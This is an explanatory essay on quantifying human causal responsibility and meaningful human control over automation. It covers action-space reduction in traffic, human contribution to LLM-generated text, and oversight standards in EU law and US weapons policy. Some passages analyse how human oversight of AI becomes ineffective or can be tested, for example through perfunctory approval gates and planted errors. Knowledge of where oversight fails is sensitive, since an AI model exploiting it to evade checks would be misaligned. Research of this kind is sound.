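People and vehicles that share a street influence each other without giving advice. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) measures this influence by how much one road user's move reduces another's safe options. An option is an acceleration of a given strength and direction over a short time window, and it is safe if it does not lead to a collision.

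The calculation compares what road user A did with what people would normally expect A to do:

reduction = [V(expected) − V(actual)] / V(expected)

V(expected) is the size of B's set of safe options if A makes the expected move, and V(actual) is its size given A's real move. In the simplest version, the expected move is to keep the same speed and direction. A result of 1 means that A left B no safe option, while a negative result means that A gave B more room. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, and limits results to between −1 and 1.)

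In one example, a robot makes a U-turn in front of a pedestrian, who slows down to let it pass. The turn removes 30 percent of the pedestrian's safe options, so the robot scores 0.3 for its effect on the pedestrian. By slowing down, the pedestrian gives the robot 10 percent more options and scores −0.1. The pedestrian's responsibility for their own path is scored separately, at 0.7, because 70 percent of their options remain.

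Speeding up can score lower than braking on this measure, even though it seems more aggressive. When two road users were about to cross paths, one that braked scored 0.1 because it stayed in the other's way, and one that accelerated scored −0.2 because it cleared the crossing sooner.

A's score does not depend on how B responds. In another example, one person approaches B from behind while a second cuts across in front. The first scores 0.2 and the second 0.1, whether B brakes and collides with the first, speeds up and collides with the second, or avoids both. This makes the score useful for studying near misses, which a count of collisions would leave out.

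The score depends on the expected move. If everyone is expected to hold their course, someone who steps to the right to make way for an oncoming pedestrian gets a negative score. If the custom is to step to the left, the same step gets a positive score, because it takes away room that the other person could have counted on. George and colleagues regard the choice of suitable expected moves as an open problem.

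The measure uses the positions and speeds in a single encounter, so it needs no record of how often people behave in certain ways. Agreement between two road users does not reduce anyone's score, and a random move counts only if it affects someone's options. George and colleagues also point out that their measure treats humans and machines alike, whereas Douer and Meyer's separates people from automation. This is both an advantage and a drawback for measuring the human contribution. A car with a driver-assistance system gets one score for its movement, which cannot be divided between the driver and the software, so a sleeping driver and an attentive one get the same score if their cars move identically.

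The measure also ignores how the road users got into their situation. If a driver is going so fast that no manoeuvre can avoid hitting a pedestrian, the expected move would also cause a collision, so the driver scores 0 for that moment, although the decision that matters was made earlier, as with the driver who has epilepsy.

The 2025 version fails when two road users independently block the same options. If two people walk towards a third who is standing between them, the third may have no safe option left, yet each walker scores 0 because stopping only one of them would not help. The guard and the smoke detector have the same problem under the ResQu formula.

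George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* by changing the moves of a whole group at once. They use a simplified grid on which each agent has 17 possible moves: it can stay put, which is the expected move, or move one to four steps in any of four directions. In an example with a robot and seven pedestrians, the robot and one pedestrian block the same two moves of another pedestrian. Each scores 0 alone, but together they have a positive score.

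An algorithm then ranks everyone who restricted a given person. It first sets aside those who gave the person more room. Then it looks for individuals, and after them small groups, whose moves took options away. In the next round, it looks for people who made a difference only in combination with those already found. The robot restricted all seven pedestrians according to this group method, but only three according to individual scores.

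George and colleagues tested the group method in simulated traffic with eight agents, running 250 cases of each of three kinds of crossing. Group effects were strongest when all the agents tried to cross aggressively, weaker when they all moved gently in the same direction, and weakest when they moved at random. The effects also faded with distance. The agents did not react to one another, so real crowds might behave differently. The algorithm gives a ranking, and George and colleagues suggest then using Shapley values to divide penalties among the people it identifies.

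### Text written with a language model

When someone asks a language model for a poem, the human acts first and the machine produces the result. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, measure how much of the text's information the human's input accounts for:

human contribution = I(x;y) / I(y) = [I(y) − I(y|x)] / I(y)

Here x is the input and y is the text. I(y) is the text's surprisal, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model would write exactly this text without any input. I(y|x) is the surprisal once the model has the input. Both describe a single text, whereas entropy is an average over many. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word or part of a word, so an analyst can multiply these to get the probability of the whole text.

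Suppose a poem has a surprisal of 400 bits without the prompt and 100 bits with it. The prompt accounts for 300 of the 400 bits, so the human contribution is 75 percent.

To test the measure, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 texts from each of four fields: research abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They gave language models four levels of human input. At the highest level, the model polished a complete text. At the others, it wrote a new text from a summary, a title, or a subject of a few words. Poems had only the first three levels because their titles were so short. For news, the input at the four levels averaged 533, 78, 9 and 4 words.

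The measured contribution fell at each step in every field, for both models in the main test. It also fell when the model had to write a longer text from the same title. Telling the model to choose rare words or imitate human writing might have inflated the score, but it made little difference.

Xie and colleagues then compared the measure with human judgment. For each of 1,500 pairs of inputs and outputs, three annotators chose the one with the higher human contribution. The majority agreed with the measure in 95.93 percent of pairs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the sample contained only pairs whose measured contributions differed by more than 0.1, and most disagreements came from pairs that differed by less than 0.2. The instructions also defined human contribution as the proportion of information that came from the human. The result therefore shows that people's estimates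 of this proportion match the calculation, but not that they would have chosen the same definition themselves.

In real conversations with ChatGPT, the measure was 92.86 percent for one request to edit a text and 16.14 percent for one request for creative writing. Xie and colleagues did not have access to ChatGPT's probabilities, so they calculated them with a different model, Llama-3. In their tests, using a substitute model preserved the order of the four levels.

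Xie and colleagues acknowledge that information is not the same as effort or originality. Someone would get a high score for pasting in another writer's article for polishing, or for asking the model to repeat a page of random letters, but no credit for carefully choosing the best of fifty generated drafts. Raising the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choices are, also lowers the score, even if the person's input stays the same.

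The logic is almost the reverse of the ResQu model's. Xie and colleagues credit the human with what the human's input explains, while Douer and Meyer credit the human with what the automation leaves unexplained. Applying both to the same cases, with averages in place of single texts where necessary, gives very different results:

| Case | Unexplained by the automation (ResQu) | Explained by the human (Xie and colleagues) |
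|---|---|---|
| Presses a button when a bulb lights up | 0% | 100% |
| Perfect inspector who never sees the aid | 55% | 100% |
| Guard and smoke detector | 0% | 100% |
| Person and timer with two switches | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 100% | 100% |
| Publishes the poem above without editing it | 0% | 75% |

Xie and colleagues' formula works badly when the human acts at the end of the process. In the first row, the person's press fully predicts the shot, so the formula gives the person all the credit. The ResQu formula works badly when the human acts at the start. In the last row, the published poem is exactly what the model wrote, so the formula gives the person no credit, however detailed the prompt was.

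Partial information decomposition explains the rest of the table. Both formulas include the human's unique information, but the ResQu formula adds synergistic information and Xie and colleagues' formula adds redundant information. The latter therefore gives a full score to an inspector who works alone, but it does not distinguish an expert who has the final word from someone who just obeys. Neither formula distinguishes judgment from random choice.

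Xie and colleagues also developed a version for texts whose prompt is unknown. It estimates the minimum human contribution by assuming that, given a plausible prompt, the text's average surprisal per token (a word or part of a word) would not exceed a set limit. For Llama-3 they set this limit at about 0.55, based on a sample of real prompts. If a text has an average surprisal of 2.2 per token without a prompt, the minimum human contribution is (2.2 − 0.55) / 2.2, or 75 percent.

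This estimate agreed with the annotators on 92.87 percent of the same pairs. It also distinguished human writing from AI writing well. In four collections of texts, a randomly chosen human text would score higher than a randomly chosen AI text 96 to 99 percent of the time. But the estimate brings back the problem of the hidden aid. Someone who writes a routine letter alone may get a low score because a model could have written much the same letter from a short prompt. Xie and colleagues intend the estimate to capture what a language model could not easily have produced, so it is useful for finding original work but a poor guide to who wrote something.

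### Choosing a measure

The measures need different data, and an analyst should first decide which question matters.

| Measure | Data it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human share (ResQu) | Joint frequencies of the automation's outputs and the system's actions, or a model that predicts them | How much of what the system does is unpredictable from the automation? |
| Causation strength | Sensitivities of the person and the automation as they change over time | When does the automation sway the person, and how much responsibility does the person keep? |
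| Counterfactual blameworthiness | A causal model of the system, a definition of a bad outcome and a reference policy | Did this way of working make the bad outcome more likely? |
| Feasible action-space reduction | Positions, speeds and moves in one encounter, and an expected move for each road user | How far did one road user, or a group, restrict another's safe options? |
| Human contribution to a text | The text, the human's input and a language model's probabilities; the text and probabilities alone for a minimum | How much of the text's information does the human's input account for? |

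## What the measure implies for meaningful human control

Laws and policies on AI seldom mention shares of responsibility. They more often call for meaningful human control, which means that people have real, informed influence over what an automated system does, not just a formal role. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Most parties to the debate support the idea but have no agreed definition of it, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

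Douer and Meyer propose the human share as a way to measure how meaningful a person's involvement is. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person has meaningful control over a system only if they have some causal responsibility for what it does.
2. The human share measures that responsibility.
3. As automation becomes much better than the person at the task, the human share approaches zero.
4. A rule that merely keeps a human in the loop therefore does not secure meaningful control.

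Douer and Meyer expect future weapons to outperform people at telling combatants from civilians and at estimating the risk of harm. Society could then let such systems run without a human, limit how far automation goes, or compromise by making systems ever more capable while keeping a human in the loop. They warn that this human may be there only to satisfy a regulation, and might lose motivation or blame themselves for outcomes they barely influenced.

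The conclusion about rules is sound, and the example of a person who presses a button whenever a bulb lights up is enough to prove it. The argument also suggests that people will inevitably lose control as automation improves, but this more pessimistic conclusion depends on whether the premises hold.

### Influence and control

Control requires more than causal influence. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that someone can make a substantial difference through intentional actions and still lack the psychological capacity to respond well, or misjudge what the system can do. The students who overruled a better aid had a human share of over 40 percent, but their influence led to worse results than they wanted.

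Whether influence is necessary for control depends on which decisions the analyst counts. Suppose the factory in the inspection task removes the operator and lets the better aid (d' = 2.3) send items straight to the bin. A manager chooses the aid's criterion, β. The aid rejects 425 of every 1,000 items when β is 1 and 786 when β is 0.03. The choice between these settings determines the outcome for 361 items in every 1,000, yet the human share is 0 because the setting stays the same all year and so has no entropy.

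The result changes if the analyst compares many factories. Suppose half the managers choose each setting, and the analyst treats the sensor's reading as the automation's variable and the setting as the human's. The reading leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome for the 361 items with readings between the two cutoffs, and none for the others. H(Z|Y) is therefore 0.361 bits, H(Z) is 0.968 bits, and the managers' share is 37 percent. The formula can measure control through settings only if the settings vary and the analyst counts them as a human contribution.

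Another weakness of treating the human share as a measure of causal responsibility is that a working veto can leave no trace in the record. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) consider an overseer who watches a system and deliberately does not step in. The overseer makes no causal difference to the output but would have stopped a faulty one, and Baum and Laux regard that readiness as a large part of effective oversight. A share near zero is therefore a reason to test the overseer, for instance with planted errors, rather than proof that nobody is in control.

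### When the aid deserves less trust

The human share approaches zero only if the operator has good reason to follow the aid. An operator should rely less on an aid with different priorities, which raises the share, but first has to notice the difference. This is easy with an aid that has a β of 0.03, because it flags 79 percent of items when only 40 percent are defective. It is much harder with a system that departs from the operator's priorities in one case in 1,000. The operator would have to check about 3,000 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one departure, and would also have to recognise it.

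Noticing the problem does not necessarily solve it. Suppose the better aid's verdict is no more reliable than a coin toss for one item in five, and the operator cannot tell which items these are. The aid's hit rate falls from 87.5 to 80 percent, and its false-alarm rate rises from 12.5 to 20 percent. For a rational operator with a d' of 1, the results per 1,000 items are:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Aid works properly | 707 |
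| Aid is unreliable, operator knows and adjusts | 553 |
| Aid is unreliable, operator does not notice | 542 |

The operator who adjusts has a human share of about a third, compared with 12 percent when the aid works properly. This large gain in influence recovers only 11 points, because the operator has little good evidence to use in place of the aid's. If people are much weaker than the system at the task, they take on more responsibility when they rightly suspect it, but are not much better protected.

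### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of control on theories of moral responsibility. They adapt the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control, on which people are responsible for an action if it came from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. For an autonomous system, they propose two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
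- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

*Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study about decision aids for physicians, quotes a more demanding version of tracing that requires the system's actions to lead back to somebody's "proper moral understanding", so formally naming a responsible person would not be enough.

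At the dairy, the "empty" alert fails the tracking condition in one respect, because it cannot respond to a refill made half an hour earlier. Tracing leads past the operator to whoever decided that operators should obey an alert that is wrong about once a month, provided that person understood the risk. If nobody understood it, the dairy lacked meaningful control, however carefully the operator behaved.

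*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains how far tracking departs from engineering ideas of control. Tracking depends less on a causal link between person and machine than on whether the machine's behaviour changes with its controllers' reasons and goals.

The human share of responsibility can fall as tracking, the system's responsiveness to its user's reasons, improves. In the inspection task, the operator's share is 12 percent with an aid that matches the operator's priorities, compared with 73 percent with an aid whose priorities are unsuitable. A system that tracked its user's reasons perfectly and had all the facts would always do what the user would have chosen, so the user's share would be 0. A regulator who required a high human share would give designers an incentive to make systems less responsive to their users.

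Tracking, however, has no unit and is hard to verify. *Many roads lead to Rome* notes that someone must decide whose moral reasons count and which of those reasons are relevant. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still vague and contested in law. Even if a system's advice always sounds right to a user, that does not confirm that the system tracks the user's reasons, because advice from a system that was good at persuasion would also sound right.

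### Gates, switches and settings

Baum and Laux classify human involvement by what would happen without the human. A person "in the loop" has what they call a constitutive role, because the system produces no decision until that person contributes. A person "on the loop" has a corrective role, because the system decides by default but the person can block or change the result.

Older scales of automation treat the move from requiring approval to allowing objections as another small step. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to object. The ResQu model can assign the human the same share of responsibility in both arrangements if the person makes the same choices in each. Baum and Laux agree that the two look alike whenever the person intervenes, but approval is necessary for every output, while an objection is necessary only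 for the outputs it changes.

Baum and Laux argue that a gate, where the process needs a person's approval to continue, may give no control, because someone who must click "approve" on every case can do so without thinking. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. An overseer should also check the person whose approval the process needs. If nobody else can oversee the system in real time, they recommend adding independent reviewers at other levels, such as one who looks for patterns across many decisions and one who checks compliance with the law.

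People can also exercise corrective control before the system acts. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a self-driving car brakes too fast in an emergency for anyone to intervene. Someone who can adjust the brakes' sensitivity, and revise the setting after seeing how the car behaves, still has some control over emergency braking. Baum and Laux think this anticipatory control may remain workable for AI agents that act too quickly, or on too large a scale, for people to review each action.

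Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control without mentioning the machine at all. People are in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things:

- the ability to set goals and change them
- a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
- parts of the system that pursue compatible goals

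People can lose control at a low level without losing it higher up. A factory owner whose inspectors only follow an aid's recommendations may still be in control if the owner decides what counts as a defect, finds out how many defective items reach customers, and can replace the aid.

This is a good reply to the pessimistic reading of Douer and Meyer's argument, but it depends on the owner's sources of information. If the factory's only record of defects is the aid's classifications, the owner cannot tell when the aid starts to miss a new kind of fault. A person or a separate instrument has to check at least a sample of items independently. Control over the whole system therefore still relies on people who can judge individual cases, though they don't have to judge every one.

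### Designing an informed role

Douer and Meyer conclude that people have a substantial share of responsibility only when they contribute something the automation lacks, such as an independent source of information or the ability to choose actions better. Designers can also raise the human share by making the automation worse, so a high share is a poor target in itself. It is more useful to look for changes that give people more influence because they know more.

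The most reliable is independent evidence. Suppose a person and an aid each have a d' of 2.3 and combine everything they observe in the best possible way. If r is the correlation between their readings for items in the same condition, their combined sensitivity is:

d'(combined) = 2.3 × √[2 / (1 + r)]

| Correlation between readings | Combined d' | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.25 | 94.8% |
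| 0.5 | 2.66 | 90.8% |
| 0.9 | 2.36 | 88.1% |
| 1 | 2.30 | 87.5% |

If the person sees only what the aid sees and interprets it in the same way, they add nothing. If the person's evidence is independent of the aid's, the two together make fewer than half as many mistakes as either alone. Getting extra evidence from a second sensor, a phone call or a site visit takes money and time, but it doesn't reduce accuracy if the person uses it well.

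Long use of a system can erode this independence. Baum and Laux describe a doctor in intensive care whose sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow an AI warning system. The doctor still overrides some alerts, but the system helped form the judgment behind those overrides, so the doctor may miss the same problems it does. One precaution is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's, as the physicians in the dermatology study did, though this makes every case take longer.

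Meaningful human control requires enough time. An inspector who receives 1,000 items an hour and can examine 200 properly will have to follow the aid on most of the rest, whatever the job description requires. The factory could slow the line, hire more inspectors, or choose which items a person should examine.

This last approach, selective referral, has the aid settle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person. In the inspection task, the better aid could refer every item whose reading falls close to its cutoff. The operator, with a d' of 1, would then decide those items alone. The expected results per 1,000 items are:

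| Items referred to the operator | Human share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 700 |
| 145 | 15% | 732 |
| 208 | 21% | 727 |
| 425 | 43% | 648 |
| All | 100% | 260 |

An operator who sees the aid's classification of all 1,000 items and uses it rationally scores 707 and has a 12 percent share of the responsibility. Referring only 208 items to the operator gives the operator more influence and produces better results, for about a fifth of the work. The aid is much better than the operator overall, but on those 208 items it would be right only 64 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the operator.

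Beyond a certain point, a larger human share of responsibility lowers accuracy. Raising the share from 21 to 43 percent lowers the score by 79 points, because the operator takes over items on which the aid is more accurate. The gain from referring items to the operator also depends on the operator having evidence independent of the aid's. If items that are hard for the aid tend to be hard for people too, and the operator is right on only 60 percent of the 208 referred items, the score falls to 681, which is lower than with no operator.

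Liu and Xu recommend dividing decisions by risk instead of by the machine's uncertainty. AI would handle routine tasks alone, make suggestions under supervision for tasks of moderate risk, and act only as a support tool where the stakes are high, as in surgery or the use of weapons. This puts people in charge where mistakes matter most, even though they may not be better judges there than the AI. If the factory reserved its 100 most critical items for the operator working alone, it could expect 31 mistakes instead of the aid's 12 or 13. There may be moral reasons to accept the extra mistakes, and people may know things about high-stakes cases that the system does not, but the fact that a decision is risky isn't enough to show that either is true.

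### Three legal standards

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Baum and Laux observe that the article's wording concerns whether a human took part, so a perfunctory approval could satisfy it.

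In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend, even if a human formally makes that decision. The human share could help to show how strongly the lender draws on the score. Suppose a score marks 200 of 1,000 applicants as bad risks, and the loan officer accepts two of those 200 and refuses two of the other 800. The officer's share is 5 percent. Such a low share would justify a closer look at how the officer works, though an officer who studied every file and mostly agreed with the score could have the same share.

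Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The Act, adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the date when this requirement would start to apply to most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it.

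This standard comes closer than Article 22 to what meaningful control requires, and it handles vetoes better than the ResQu model does. An alert overseer who never needs to intervene could meet it even with a human share of 0. However, it is difficult to prove that the overseer would succeed if needed. Baum and Laux acknowledge that it is hard to set thresholds for effective oversight when nobody knows what counts as safe enough. A log of overrides that records how many were right would provide some evidence, and planting errors to test whether the overseer catches them would provide more.

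The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires that operators get clear feedback on a weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating these categories rather than replacing them.

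The directive does not require a human in the loop for every attack. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before deployment. The exemptions include supervised systems that target equipment, such as incoming missiles, to defend bases or ships from sudden attacks. Douer and Meyer, writing about the earlier version of the directive, describe US policy as limiting autonomous weapons to such uses. Under the 2023 version, senior officials can approve others.

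The directive contains no test of how much the operator's judgment affects the result. An analyst applying the ResQu model would want to know how often operators reject the targets a system proposes, and what information they have that the system lacks. An operator could have clear displays, full training and complete authority, as the directive intends, and still have a share of responsibility near zero if the weapon classifies targets far better than the operator does.

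Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, also reports that President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on June 5, 2026. The deadline was early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Five days after the order, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that specifies what human judgment would involve. Weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and manual control as a fallback, and the military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion.

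Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the example of the light bulb and the button, later worked on updating the directive as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by requiring in law that humans keep their central role in decisions about force. Much would depend on the wording, since a law that required only a human decision would permit the button-presser in the light bulb example.

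### Target selection in the Iran war

These questions arose in practice during the US war against Iran in 2026. AI systems can analyse large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets. According to NOTUS, one of them, Anthropic's language model Claude, reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation.

In the early days of the war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school. NOTUS reports that the school was labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The mistake drew scrutiny to the use of AI to identify targets.

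A Defense Department official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully.

A human may have been in the loop for every target even if the people approving them had very little influence. Officers may also have examined each target closely, with the mistake coming entirely from a database that people had compiled. Knowing that a human made the final decision is enough to establish who had authority, but not how often officers rejected proposed targets or whether they had any way to tell that this one was wrong.

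The speed is concerning, but it is weak evidence. A thousand attacks in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. But many teams may have worked in parallel, and planners may have chosen some targets long before the war, so the average does not show how long anybody spent on the school.

Directive 3000.09 may not have applied to this part of the process. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and a program that suggests targets to officers is probably one of these. If so, the officers' influence was least subject to specific rules at the stage when someone could have discovered that the building was a school.

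The data needed to calculate a human share are not public. An analyst would need the list of targets that AI proposed and the officers' decision on each one. To judge whether the officers' role was informed, the analyst would also need to know what evidence they saw, how long they had, and which targets later proved to be mistakes. The records and the database of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate committee's bill would supply part of this information.

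The officers' share of responsibility would not be enough to determine whether they could have saved the school. They might have rejected a third of all proposed targets for good reasons, which would give them a substantial share. But if they checked the building against the same outdated records that had produced the wrong label, they had no way to see the error, which a recent satellite image might have revealed.
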